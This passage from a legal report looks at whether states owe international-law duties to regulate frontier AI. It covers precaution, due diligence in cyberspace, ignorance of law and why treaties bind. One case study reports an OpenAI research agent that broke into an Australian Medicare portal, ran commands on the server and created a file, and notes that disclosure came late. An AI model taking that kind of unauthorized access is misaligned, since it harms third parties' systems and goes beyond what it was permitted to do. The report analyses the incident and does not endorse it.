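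The article's own footnotes contain much of the contrary evidence. In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that, at least outside environmental law, the principle had yet to be authoritatively formulated. A WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In 2011 a chamber of the UN's law of the sea tribunal saw only "a trend" towards making it custom. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ accepted that precaution might help to interpret the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but would not use it to reverse the burden of proof. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden want such a reversal for AI, so that developers must prove a model safe before release. They concede that this version of the principle lacks sufficient international support.

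The climate opinion also weakens the premise. The Court held that the duties to prevent environmental harm and to cooperate in protecting the environment are customary law. It listed precaution separately, among principles that guide how other rules are interpreted and applied. Many participants had raised precaution, so the Court could have called it a freestanding duty. Since it did not do so for the climate, where the principle fits best, a court is unlikely to do so for AI.

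A weaker form of the argument can still hold. If a state already owes a duty of care under the right to life or the duty of prevention, precaution affects how a judge reads that duty, and a government could not defend itself merely by saying that scientists still disagreed. The test in the 2011 ruling was "plausible indications of potential risks", and the warnings of many leading AI researchers may well meet it. In one 2022 survey that the article cites, more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

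But the weaker form also requires less. The Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* deliberately leaves open what form regulation should take, so a state with a modest safety law could claim to have complied.

Precaution can also be read as permitting regulation without requiring it. WTO rulings have allowed governments to base health measures on a respected minority opinion in science. A country that banned untested AI models could use similar reasoning if a trading partner complained, but that reasoning would not oblige the countries where companies build the models to do anything.

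Druzin and his colleagues favour human rights law partly because it comes with courts and monitoring bodies. This advantage is limited for frontier AI. China signed the UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but does not allow individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee and has long denied that the treaty protects people outside American territory. Druzin and his colleagues reply that the right to life is also part of customary law, which would bind both countries. That is convincing for killings by a government's own agents, but it is much less clear that custom obliges a government to regulate a laboratory to protect people on another continent.

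### Due diligence in cyberspace

The harm AI already does across borders mostly travels through computer networks, and states have argued about their duties there for over a decade. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States and China, agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed through information technology. The wording closely follows *Corfu Channel*, but the group listed it as a voluntary norm.

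France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Japan, among others, have since said that due diligence in cyberspace is a legal obligation. The African Union took a similar view in a 2024 common position. China has also published a paper on sovereignty that rejects knowingly allowing such use of a state's territory. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and *opinio juris* that would support such a general obligation. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. Britain argues that states would not have listed the rule as voluntary if they thought it was already law.

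Doubters and supporters disagree partly about how general a customary rule is. Doubters look for state practice specific to cyberspace and find too little. Supporters say nobody needs to prove the *Corfu Channel* rule again for each new technology, because servers stand on territory just as lookout posts do. They get some support from the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the Court applied the law of armed conflict to those weapons even though most of that law's principles predate them.

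The supporters have the stronger argument, but they have to accept the old rule's limits along with its authority. The rule applies only when a state knows, or ought to know, about an activity. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law by independent experts, applies due diligence to cyber operations that would have serious adverse consequences for another state. Most of its experts nevertheless rejected any general duty to take preventive measures or monitor networks. One reason to be wary of such a duty is that a government could only fulfil it by watching everyone's traffic.

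This objection is weaker for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, they do so in very large facilities, and governments know who they are, whereas a criminal can run a hacking operation from a rented server that no official has heard of. Washington could require OpenAI to keep records of what its agents do online without reading private citizens' email. So a state might have to supervise its AI developers even if it reasonably denies having to police the whole internet.

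The dispute also affects whether the United States could claim an exemption as a persistent objector. Its 2021 statement would support that claim if due diligence in cyberspace is a new rule, but it came more than seventy years too late if the rule is only *Corfu Channel* applied to computers.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how far these duties reach. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health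 agency, the agent turned to the Medicare portal and made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of agent runs. It informed Australia on 10 September by emailing a public tip-off address, where the message went unnoticed for almost a day and a half. The prime minister's office heard about it another week later. In late September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complained about the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

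To hold the United States responsible, Australia could first argue that the break-in was itself an American act. The rules of *attribution* determine whose conduct counts as a state's own. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, for that of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private conduct that it later adopts as its own. These conditions are strict. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts because there was no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations concerned.

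OpenAI has much weaker ties to the American government than the contras had. Incorporating in the United States or selling services to federal agencies does not make a company's research the conduct of the state. Nothing public suggests that an American official ordered or directed this agent, or that the government has since adopted the agent's actions as its own. The break-in is therefore not attributable to the United States.

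The legal position would be different if a federal agency had been running the agent, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", but a government could not escape responsibility for its own department by saying the same.

Australia could instead complain about what the United States failed to do. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. Iran knew what was happening, however, whereas there is no public evidence that any American official knew about the Medicare breach in June, when even OpenAI had apparently not noticed it. It is unclear whether the company told the US government in August.

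Washington almost certainly could not have been expected to know about the particular break-in. Albania's lookouts could see the water in front of them, but no official could have picked out one run among billions on a company's servers. A duty to prevent harm can arise from less knowledge than that, though. In its 2007 judgment on the Srebrenica genocide, the ICJ held that a state's duty to prevent genocide arises once the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. If the same idea applies here, Australia need only show that Washington should have seen the risk. The American government had tested models before release, so it could hardly claim to have no idea that they could hack. It is more doubtful whether it should have expected an agent to hack a foreign government during routine research. Cyprus Mail describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an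 AI agent hacking a government website.

If the risk was foreseeable, the United States would have owed reasonable care, which under *Pulp Mills* includes adopting rules and enforcing them with some vigilance. Its longstanding criminal law against unauthorised access to computers is a poor fit when no human intended the access. A careful government might have required developers to confine their internal agents, monitor the agents' online activity in real time, and report any break-in to the victim within days. OpenAI took about four weeks to send its email after recording the incident. None of these requirements seems excessive for a country with American resources.

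But Australia would have trouble arguing that every careful government had such rules in June 2026, because it did not have them itself. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* (2026), which relays reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that the government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of the year. A taskforce was also checking whether OpenAI had broken existing Australian law, and government sources provisionally thought this unlikely. So Australia might be faulting the United States for not forbidding something that Australian law did not forbid either.

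Another difficulty is that the duty of prevention concerns *significant* harm, and an agent that reads program files and leaves a test file behind has probably not caused any. Australia could instead rely on *Corfu Channel* and argue that the intrusion infringed its rights, but this is also disputed. France holds that a state's unauthorised intrusion into another country's systems can violate that country's sovereignty, while Britain denies that there is any separate rule of this kind for cyberspace. Neither country developed its position to address a private company's software straying into foreign systems.

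A claim over the June breach would therefore probably fail, chiefly because the US government did not know about the breach and the damage was slight. A claim over a later breach would be stronger, because it is now public knowledge that these agents may break into foreign systems without being told to. If another agent did so next year and copied patient records, the United States could no longer call the risk unforeseeable. It could still deny that states have a legal duty of due diligence in cyberspace, and this denial will carry more weight the longer other states leave it unchallenged. Albanese took his complaint to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If Australia believes that the United States had a duty to supervise the company, it will at some point have to raise this with the US government.

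## Whether a state is bound by a duty it cannot identify

If Australia took the Medicare breach to Washington, American lawyers could reply that nobody was able to tell them in June 2026 what custom required of a government with AI companies on its territory. The reply is appealing, since most people think it unfair to hold anyone to a rule they could not have found. The argument behind it has three steps:

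1. A rule can guide only those who can find out what it requires.
2. States cannot find out in advance what custom requires of them on AI.
3. So custom does not bind them on AI, or at least they are not to blame for breaking it.

The conclusion confuses not being bound by custom with not being to blame for breaching it. A state that is not bound has done nothing wrong, but a state that is bound and blameless has still broken the law and has only an excuse, which protects it much less. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a dam system it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia, and it later pleaded necessity because it feared environmental damage. The ICJ rejected the plea in 1997 and added that even a valid plea would not have ended the treaty, because the duty to perform would have revived once the necessity had passed. If ignorance of the law were an excuse, it would presumably also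 last only until the state learned what the law was.

### Ignorance of the law as an excuse

International law does not excuse a state from a duty because the state could not identify it. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) list six circumstances that shield a state from responsibility for failing to perform a duty. They are the other state's consent, self-defence, countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, by which a wronged state tries to make the wrongdoer comply), *force majeure* (an outside event that makes performance impossible), distress (as when a pilot lands without permission to save the passengers) and necessity. The commentary also discusses a few candidates that the Commission left out, but mistake of law is not among them either.

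An earlier draft of the International Law Commission's article on *force majeure* referred to a state's knowledge that its conduct was wrongful. In the debate recorded in the Commission's *Summary record of the 2587th meeting* (1999), James Crawford, the member in charge of the topic, proposed deleting the reference. He said that a state might need to know certain facts, but that "ignorance of the law was not an excuse". Albania had to be on notice of the mines in the Corfu Channel, but did not have to know that failing to warn ships was wrongful. The final articles omit the reference.

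Even a sincere and carefully reasoned belief about the law does not excuse a state that turns out to be wrong. If a state takes a countermeasure because it wrongly thinks another state has broken the law, it "acts at its peril", in the words of the International Law Commission, and may have to answer for a breach of its own. In a 1978 dispute over air services between the United States and France, the tribunal did not decide whether a mistaken belief could justify a countermeasure because, as the Commission notes, it found that France had broken the agreement. The tribunal's remark that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation" nevertheless seems to suggest that such a belief could be enough.

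Treaty law has a similar rule. Article 48 of the Vienna Convention lets a state escape its consent to a treaty because of an error only if the error concerns a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist and that was an essential basis of its consent. Suppose two governments cap the size of training runs because both believe that no model below the cap can help anyone design a pathogen, and this was already false when they signed. Either might rely on Article 48, unless it had contributed to the error or had been on notice of it. A government that signed because its lawyers wrongly told it that the cap exempted military laboratories could not rely on it. A few commentators object that Article 48 does not mention errors of law and so does not necessarily exclude them. Even if they are right, a state could not use Article 48 to escape a customary rule, which can bind it without its specific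 consent.

### Who is entitled to fair notice

Binding a state to a duty it cannot identify could still be unfair. The demand for fair notice is strongest in criminal law, where a court may not punish someone for an act that was not a crime at the time. In *Are Sovereigns Entitled to the Benefit of the International Rule of Law?*, Waldron (2009) points out that people usually insist on such protections for the sake of individuals, whereas international law applies in the first instance to states. He suggests that its true subjects are billions of human beings. A critical reply, *Sovereign indignities*, restates his view that a state under international law is more like a government agency than a private citizen.

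A citizen who is unsure whether the law forbids something may fairly ask for the benefit of the doubt. Few people would want to give a health ministry the same benefit if it was unsure whether it could test a drug on patients without telling them. A government that is unsure whether customary international law allows it to ignore a dangerous AI laboratory is in a similar position to the ministry, because individuals at home and abroad would bear the risk.

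Waldron's critics dispute his comparison of states to agencies. *Why Sovereigns Are Entitled to (Horizontal) Benefits* argues that states are autonomous and equal members of an international society, so they can claim the rule of law in their relations with each other. *Sovereign indignities* adds that Waldron overlooks how different the organisation of international law is. States mostly have no legislature or courts above them that can tell them what their powers are, as agencies usually do.

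These are good objections, but equality between states does not justify excusing a state that could not identify its duty. If the United States escapes responsibility for that reason, Australia bears the loss, although the law was no clearer to Australia. State responsibility mostly decides who bears such losses. It requires the wrongdoer to stop and make reparation, and it sends nobody to prison, so it is closer to private law than to criminal law. In private law, courts regularly hold people to duties that were unclear until the judgment. In 1932 the House of Lords decided, by three votes to two, that a manufacturer of ginger beer owed a duty of care to a woman who said she had found a snail in her bottle. The manufacturer could not rely on the law having been unsettled when it filled the bottle.

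Custom is also clearer than the argument's second premise suggests. If a government knows that an AI agent on its territory is attacking foreign hospitals and does nothing, most international lawyers would say that it is breaking the *Corfu Channel* rule. They would disagree much more about whether it has to license training runs. Uncertainty about licensing would hardly excuse a state from its duty to act against an attack it knows about.

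### Ignorance of the facts

The argument is partly right, because ignorance of the facts can matter even though ignorance of the law does not. According to the International Law Commission, each rule determines whether a breach depends on intention, knowledge or lack of care. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. The duty of prevention requires reasonable care, which depends on what the state knew or should have known. A government can therefore plead that it had no reason to think a model could hack into hospital computer systems, but not that it had no reason to think the law required it to check.

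This distinction is harder to draw in practice than it looks. If no reasonable government in early 2026 would have monitored AI companies' internal agents, then due diligence did not require monitoring, and a state that did not monitor them needs no excuse. The vagueness of the standard therefore gives states some protection, but it does so because the duty itself required less of them.

That protection weakens as evidence of danger accumulates. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes the legal scholar Benoit Mayer's suggestion that some duties arise as soon as states perceive credible threats of serious or irreversible damage. Exactly when that happens is debatable, but a government cannot delay the duty by refusing to look at the evidence, because the *Corfu Channel* rule also covers what a state must have known.

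### What the law does not forbid

The American lawyers could make a stronger argument than ignorance by saying that nobody can find a rule because none exists, and that international law allows whatever it does not forbid. This last principle is known as the *Lotus* presumption. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight people on the Turkish ship died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. France objected that Turkey needed a rule giving it jurisdiction. In 1927 the ICJ's predecessor ruled for Turkey on its president's casting vote, holding that France had to identify a rule against the prosecution because restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed.

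The judges reasoned that the rules binding states come from the states' own free will. Vöhringer (2021), in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law*, considers such positivist assumptions untenable today, but distinguishes them from the presumption that a state's conduct is lawful unless it violates a rule. The distinction seems right, because one can believe that some rules bind states without their agreement and still expect a state that complains of a violation to identify the rule.

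Other critics attack the presumption itself. In 2010 the ICJ advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not violated international law. Judge Simma objected that the Court had treated the absence of a prohibition as settling the matter, when the law might be deliberately neutral or silent on a question. The presumption also gives no clear answer when the freedoms of two states conflict, as when the United States wants to leave its AI laboratories alone and Australia wants to run its health system without intruders.

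The *Lotus* presumption applies only where no rule exists, and a government's failure to find a rule does not prove that none exists. In a 1974 judgment on fishing off Iceland, the ICJ said that neither party carries the burden of proving the law, because knowing the law is the Court's job. So the state whose conduct is in question does not automatically win when the law is uncertain. *Lotus* would help the United States against a claim that custom specifically bans large training runs, since there is no sign of such a ban, but it would help much less against a claim based on a general duty of care that predates AI.

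If the presumption holds without exception, international law has no gaps, because whatever it does not prohibit is permitted. Not everyone accepts this. A court declares a *non liquet* ("it is not clear") when it refuses to answer a question because the law provides no answer. The drafters of Article 38 included general principles partly to prevent this, and judges still use such principles to fill gaps. The ICJ nevertheless came close to a *non liquet* in 1996, when it could not say whether a state may use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence. If custom has a true gap on some question about AI, the argument from ignorance correctly concludes that states have no duty there, but the reason is that no rule exists, not that states cannot identify one.

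### The adviser's estimate

Governments often act on legal rules they are unsure of, so the first premise is mistaken about how they use law. In Britain, the *Attorney General's Legal Guidance* (2026) tells government lawyers to estimate the chance that a decision would lose in court, using four bands: under 30 per cent, 30 to 50, 50 to 70, and over 70. The guidance also covers international law, and lawyers must consider what a court would be likely to decide even if no court has jurisdiction. They separately estimate how likely a challenge is and how much damage it would do.

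Suppose a government is deciding whether its own laboratory should carry out a very large training run. All the numbers here are invented. The run is worth 50 to the government. If it is unlawful, the government will lose 100 through compensation, retaliation and lost trust. Its legal adviser thinks it 30 per cent likely that custom forbids the run. The expected legal cost of proceeding is

0.30 × 100 = 30,

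so the government expects to gain 20 and goes ahead.

Now suppose the state had earlier signed and ratified a treaty on such runs. The adviser is 95 per cent sure that the treaty forbids this one and leaves 5 per cent for vague wording. Leaving custom aside, the expected cost becomes

0.95 × 100 = 95,

so the government expects to lose 45 and holds back. With these stakes, it will hold back whenever the adviser puts the chance of illegality above 50 per cent.

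The treaty makes this difference even if custom forbade the run all along. In that case, the government that went ahead on its adviser's 30 per cent estimate broke the law. It owes full reparation and cannot plead that the estimate was reasonable. A treaty would have prevented the breach, even though it repeated an existing prohibition, because the government acts on its adviser's estimate of the law and not on what the law actually is. If custom never forbade the run, the treaty would have created the duty and stopped the same run, so the adviser does not need to know whether custom forbade it.

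So far the example assumes that other states always respond to an unlawful run. Let *q* be the chance that they do. Under the treaty the expected penalty is 95*q*, which exceeds 50 only if *q* is above about 53 per cent. Under custom it is 30*q*, which is at most 30, so the government goes ahead however reliably other states respond. Even if they always responded, they could deter it only by raising the penalty above 50/0.30, or about 167.

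The treaty should also make a response from other states more likely. A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If other governments' lawyers share the adviser's estimates, a state that takes countermeasures over the customary rule has a 70 per cent chance of acting unlawfully itself, compared with 5 per cent over the treaty. Unclear custom therefore weakens both the pressure on a state to comply and its own reasons for complying.

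Ministers may be bolder than the example suggests. The Attorney General's Office describes a decision as "proper and constitutional" if lawyers have a tenable argument for it, even when the chance of losing is more than 70 per cent. Jones (2026), a former head of the British government's legal service, observes in *New government, new legal risk guidance* that this seems to allow action that is, say, 90 per cent likely to be unlawful if no court will ever consider it, but hopes ministers will not take this as permission to ignore the law. A dispute over an AI treaty might well never reach a court, so *q* would depend largely on whether other governments noticed the run and cared enough to act.

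The adviser's 95 per cent estimate also assumes that treaties bind the states that join them. An adviser who was only 90 per cent sure of this would lower the estimate to about 86 per cent, again leaving custom aside, and the run would still not be worth the risk. If other states were certain to respond, the treaty would stop deterring the government only if the adviser's confidence that treaties bind fell below about 53 per cent. A government's legal adviser is very unlikely to have doubts that large.

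## Why consent to a treaty creates an obligation

A government's lawyers can be almost certain that treaties bind without having settled why. This leaves room for a sceptic to argue that if treaties bind only through *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that states must keep their agreements, and that rule is custom, then the uncertainty of custom seems to extend to every treaty. The argument also assumes that no rule is more certain than its source.

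One could reply that the rule doesn't come from custom at all, but the argument fails even if it does.

### One firm rule among many doubtful ones

Many rules of customary international law are uncertain, but this does not show that the customary rule making treaties binding is uncertain, as the argument requires. English common law offers a comparison. Murder in England is still a common-law offence, which no statute defines, although the common law has always contained many unsettled questions. One of these, until 1932, was whether a manufacturer owed a duty of care to someone who drank its ginger beer. Uncertainty about that question would not have given a defence to someone on trial for murder.

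The evidence for *pacta sunt servanda* is about as strong as evidence for a customary rule can be. States have made thousands of treaties and do much of their daily business under them. The idea is also far older than modern states. *Pacta Sunt Servanda* (Wehberg, 1959) traces it to religious duty in Islam and to the needs of commerce around the Mediterranean, where the Romans saw that trade was possible only if people kept their contracts.

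States might keep treaties only because it suits them, so how they act when they break one is better evidence that they consider treaties binding. Usually they deny the breach or plead an excuse. Hungary, for example, pleaded necessity when it abandoned its dams and did not claim that treaties have no legal force. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ held that a state confirms a rule when it defends an apparent breach by appealing to exceptions within that rule, even if the defence fails. Follesdal relies on this passage in *The Significance of State Consent* to explain how states show that they accept a rule as law.

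A government can break a treaty and still acknowledge that it is acting unlawfully. In August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, famously complained to the British ambassador that Britain was going to war over a "scrap of paper", the 1839 treaty that guaranteed Belgium's neutrality. Yet earlier that day he had told the German parliament that marching into Belgium was contrary to international law. He pleaded necessity and promised to make good the wrong once Germany had achieved its military aims.

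Even an insincere excuse, as many no doubt are, can make a government look less bad only if other states accept the rule. Follesdal also points out that it makes little sense to ask what a state feels or believes. On his account, states show that they accept a rule as law by treating it as a reason that overrides other reasons, and pleading an excuse is one way of doing that.

The premise that no rule is more certain than its source is also doubtful, because what a rule depends on is different from how people know about it. People knew that seven and five make twelve long before anyone tried to derive arithmetic from set theory, and if the derivation contained a mistake, they would give up the derivation rather than the sum. Most international lawyers would likewise give up their theory of custom before they gave up the belief that treaties bind. They could be wrong, and they have a professional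 interest in the belief.

### Where the explanation stops

Even someone who is sure that treaties bind can ask why. If the answer is that custom requires states to keep their treaties, we can ask why custom binds, and then ask the same about whatever is offered as the reason. Legal theorists have proposed different places to stop.

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), divided legal rules into *primary rules*, which tell people what they must or must not do, and *secondary rules*, which govern how people make, identify, change and apply primary rules. A ban on releasing untested AI models would be a primary rule. The rule that a treaty binds the states that join it is secondary, because it lets states create such bans. *The ethics of state consent to international law* (Pavel, 2025) describes the whole Vienna Convention as a set of secondary rules.

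Hart thought that a developed legal system rests on a *rule of recognition*, which officials use to tell what is law. In Britain the rule is, roughly, that whatever Parliament enacts is law. It exists because judges and other officials follow it and criticise those who do not, and no further law makes it valid. Hart compared asking whether it is legally valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris, which people used to check all other measurements, was itself a metre long.

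Hart doubted that international law had a rule of recognition. He still thought it could bind, because a society can accept rules as binding one by one without a master rule that identifies them. According to Besson's *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making* (2016), he regarded *pacta sunt servanda* as simply a principle of customary law. Besson agrees with him that consent cannot be what makes treaties law, but thinks international law does have a rule of recognition. On either view, the explanation ends with a fact about how states behave and what they accept. If governments stopped treating treaties as binding, the duty to keep them would gradually disappear. It is hard to see how any law could survive once everyone had stopped treating it as law, though some people will find this too fragile a basis.

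Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist, held that what people do never settles what they ought to do, so a norm can get its validity only from another norm, not from a fact. A tax inspector's demand is valid because of a regulation, the regulation because of a statute, and the statute because of the constitution. The chain ends in a *basic norm*, which nobody enacted but which lawyers have to presuppose to treat the rest as law. For international law, Kelsen came to formulate it as the norm that states ought to behave as they have customarily behaved. On this view, *pacta sunt servanda* is a customary rule that gets its validity from the basic norm.

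No one can prove Kelsen's basic norm, and a sceptic may refuse to presuppose it. But the sceptic would then have to give up the rest of international law as well. A government could not refuse to presuppose the norm when its own treaty on AI became inconvenient and still accuse a neighbour of violating its borders.

Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British lawyer who led the International Law Commission's work on the law of treaties in the late 1950s, denied that *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that treaties must be kept, needs any source. He argued in a 1958 essay that no legal system could let states make agreements and then ignore them, because an agreement that nobody has to keep is not an agreement. His 1959 report to the United Nations dealt with consent and the rule in separate articles.

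Fitzmaurice's argument shows at most that if states can make legal agreements, they have to keep them. Similarly, a debt is by definition something the debtor has to pay, but this does not show that anyone owes money. Whether states can make legal agreements is a factual question. The best answer is Hart's, that states have long accepted a practice of making them.

### If there were no custom at all

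If custom creates no obligations, perhaps because it is only a name for patterns of self-interest, as Goldsmith and Posner argue, treaties could still bind states through the general principles of law, which Article 38 lists as a separate source. Keeping agreements could count as such a principle because every developed legal system enforces at least some agreements. *General Principles of Law as Applied by International Courts and Tribunals* (Cheng, 1987) includes *pacta sunt servanda* among these principles and quotes a description of a treaty as "a solemn compact between nations" with the essential qualities of a contract.

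A general principle of law would give treaty law much less detail than custom does. Legal systems differ on which promises are binding. English law normally enforces a promise only if the other side gave something in return, while French law has no such requirement. One can infer from what legal systems share that states must keep their agreements, but hardly how a war or a change of circumstances affects an agreement about AI. States outside the Vienna Convention would have to settle many such points in each new treaty.

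Treaties might also bind only as promises, as a promise between friends does. Besson grants that this is possible but denies that it would make treaties a source of law. If they bound only this way, an AI treaty would have no more legal force than a political commitment, although breaking it could still be wrong.

Someone who thinks custom is not law because states follow it only when it serves their interests has the same reason to reject treaties, since states often keep those out of self-interest too. This objection applies to treaties directly, whether or not they depend on custom, so clarifying custom would not answer it.

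### The Vienna Convention and the states outside it

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty in force is "binding upon the parties to it", and they must perform it in good faith. Good faith rules out evading the treaty through technicalities. If a state had promised to test every model above a certain size, it could not let a developer split a model in two just to avoid the test. Under Article 27, a state also cannot use its domestic law as an excuse, so the United States could not defend a breach by pointing out that Congress had refused to pass the necessary statute.

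More than a hundred states, including China, have joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States and France have not, and France cast the only vote against the text when a conference adopted it in 1969. The Convention therefore does not apply as a treaty between the United States and China, or between France and any other state.

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) matters even to states that have not joined it, because much of it records rules that bind every state. Pavel explains that it codified existing customary rules and also created some new ones. *Pacta sunt servanda*, the rule in Article 26 that treaties must be kept, clearly belongs with the existing rules, since the preamble calls it "universally recognized". On Follesdal's reading, states that agreed to Article 26 confirmed a duty they already regarded as binding rather than taking on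 a new one.

This report cites the Convention, itself a treaty, only as evidence that states accept the rule that treaties bind, so the argument is not circular. Similarly, a man's letter saying that he owes his sister money is evidence of the debt, even though the letter did not create it.

The American government has long accepted that many of the Convention's provisions state customary law, and the ICJ applies them on that basis. In 1999, a dispute between Botswana and Namibia over an island in the Chobe River depended on an 1890 treaty between Britain and Germany. The Court interpreted the treaty by the Convention's rules, although neither Botswana nor Namibia had joined the Convention.

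Not all of the Convention is custom, however. Article 66 sets procedures, including recourse to the ICJ, for certain disputes over whether a treaty is invalid or has ended. According to Pavel, it has attracted more *reservations* (statements by which a state joining a treaty excludes part of it) than any other article. Cuba, for example, objected that states should settle such disputes only by a method they have both agreed on. China has also excluded the article. So the United States and China have to keep their treaties, but neither has accepted these procedures for deciding whether a treaty is valid.

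### What consent explains

A simpler answer, that treaties bind because states consent to them, is incomplete. Consent explains why one country has a duty under a treaty while its neighbour has none, but not why consenting creates that duty. If states are bound by their consent because they once consented to be bound by it, the earlier consent needs the same explanation. Follesdal objects that consent cannot rest on consent "all the way down", and Besson takes the same objection from Hart. Nobody asked South Sudan, a new state in 2011, whether it agreed that treaties bind, yet its first treaties bound it.

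Consent to a treaty is like saying "I do" at a wedding. Those words marry the couple because the law of marriage gives them that effect, whether or not the couple ever agreed to that law. Similarly, a state's consent creates a duty because *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that agreements must be kept, gives it that effect. A treaty also does not need every state's consent to be law. As Besson notes, states can validly conclude a treaty without a particular state, although it will not bind that state.

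This explains the legal effect of consent, but not why states ought to have such a practice or why it is wrong to break a treaty. Follesdal bases his answer on a principle he calls *non-manipulation*, that it is wrong to deliberately lead others to expect something of you and then frustrate that expectation. Suppose China cancels a military AI project because the United States has promised by treaty to cancel its own. If the United States continues its own project, it has used the promise to change what China does for its own advantage.

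Follesdal prefers the principle of non-manipulation to the idea that breaking a treaty is free riding, or taking the benefits of a practice without doing one's part. A duty of fairness would arise only once a state had benefited from others' compliance, but a treaty binds from the day it enters into force. The principle also covers custom, because states that take part in a customary practice lead others to rely on it. On his view, treaties and custom therefore bind for much the same reason, and consent is just an unusually precise way of telling others what to expect.

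The account has at least two difficulties. States also create expectations on purpose when they make political commitments, so the principle seems to condemn breaking those too, and it does not explain what is special about a treaty. Follesdal can reply that by consenting to a treaty, a state also signals that it would regard a breach as a violation of its legal obligations. That seems right, but the signal only works if a legal practice already exists.

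The other difficulty, an old one for theories of promising, is that China is entitled to rely on the American promise largely because the promise obliges the United States, so China's expectation can't be the whole source of the obligation. Here, too, the natural reply is that states have a general practice of keeping treaties, which makes it reasonable to rely on one. The moral principle explains why it is wrong to abuse this practice, but the practice is still needed to make reliance reasonable.

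### The case against requiring consent

Some critics accept that consent creates obligations but object to how much international law depends on it. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, argues that requiring consent gives every state a veto over changes to its obligations, which favours the status quo even when almost everyone would gain from a change.

Suppose ten states are considering a treaty that requires outside tests of frontier models. Nine of them would gain 10 each, and the tenth, where most of the developers work, would lose 20. The ten together would gain 70, but the tenth would refuse to join. The others could offer it 25 to join and still keep 65 between them. But each of the nine would rather the others paid, and the tenth has an incentive to exaggerate its losses. Guzman thinks such concessions help but are not enough for the largest problems.

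The usual defence of letting states veto rules is that they would ignore rules they had not accepted. Guzman replies that consent improves compliance partly by making the rules less demanding. A rule that people must breathe oxygen would have perfect compliance but change nothing. The ban on war crimes is broken in almost every significant conflict, but it is worth having because there would probably be more war crimes without it. Consent also does not guarantee compliance. Developing countries accepted the World Trade Organization's rules on patents and copyright because they could not join the organisation otherwise, and their compliance has been a major issue ever since.

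Guzman's remedy is to expect more compliance with the non-binding standards that international organisations and tribunals produce. This is unlikely to work for frontier AI at present. An American government that rejects centralised international control of AI would probably not follow a testing standard that an international body adopted over its objections. It is also the government that could enforce the standard against most frontier developers.

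Lister (2011), in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, draws on John Locke's social contract theory and argues that actual consent can justify much of international law, because cooperation between states differs from cooperation within one. States do sign treaties, whereas hardly anyone has signed a contract with their own government. Lister makes an exception for *jus cogens*, the small set of rules, such as the ban on genocide, that no state may set aside by agreement.

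Besson offers a narrower defence of consent. Democratic states reasonably disagree about what international law should require, and she argues that letting each state decide whether to accept a rule is the best available way to give their peoples an equal voice. It also gives small states some protection against large ones. She does not think that consent makes law legitimate, since one can consent to do wrong. Her argument is awkward for frontier AI, because it would give the United States a better claim than China to refuse a rule. Follesdal objects that people in undemocratic states also have an interest in not being dominated from abroad, and that other states benefit when such governments can make reliable promises. In law, the Chinese government's consent binds China just as American consent binds the United States.

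Pavel questions whether the veto protects sovereignty. It protects a state from rules it dislikes, but not from what other states do with the same freedom. Australia, for example, has never had to accept a treaty on frontier AI that it did not want, yet that did not stop an OpenAI agent from getting into its Medicare portal. Pavel therefore favours more rules that bind without consent. Her criticism is persuasive, especially for the many countries that do not build frontier models, but the states that do build them would have to agree to any reform that introduced such rules. The dispute does not weaken treaties that states have already accepted, because Guzman and Pavel want more ways to create international rules without reducing duties under treaties.

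### Governments that bind later generations

If the United States ratified an AI treaty in 2027, it might still be bound in 2060, when many of its people would have been too young to vote in 2027 or not yet born. Thomas Jefferson thought it unacceptable for one generation to bind another in this way. In 1789 he wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated that no law or public debt should last more than 19 years, because by then most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead.

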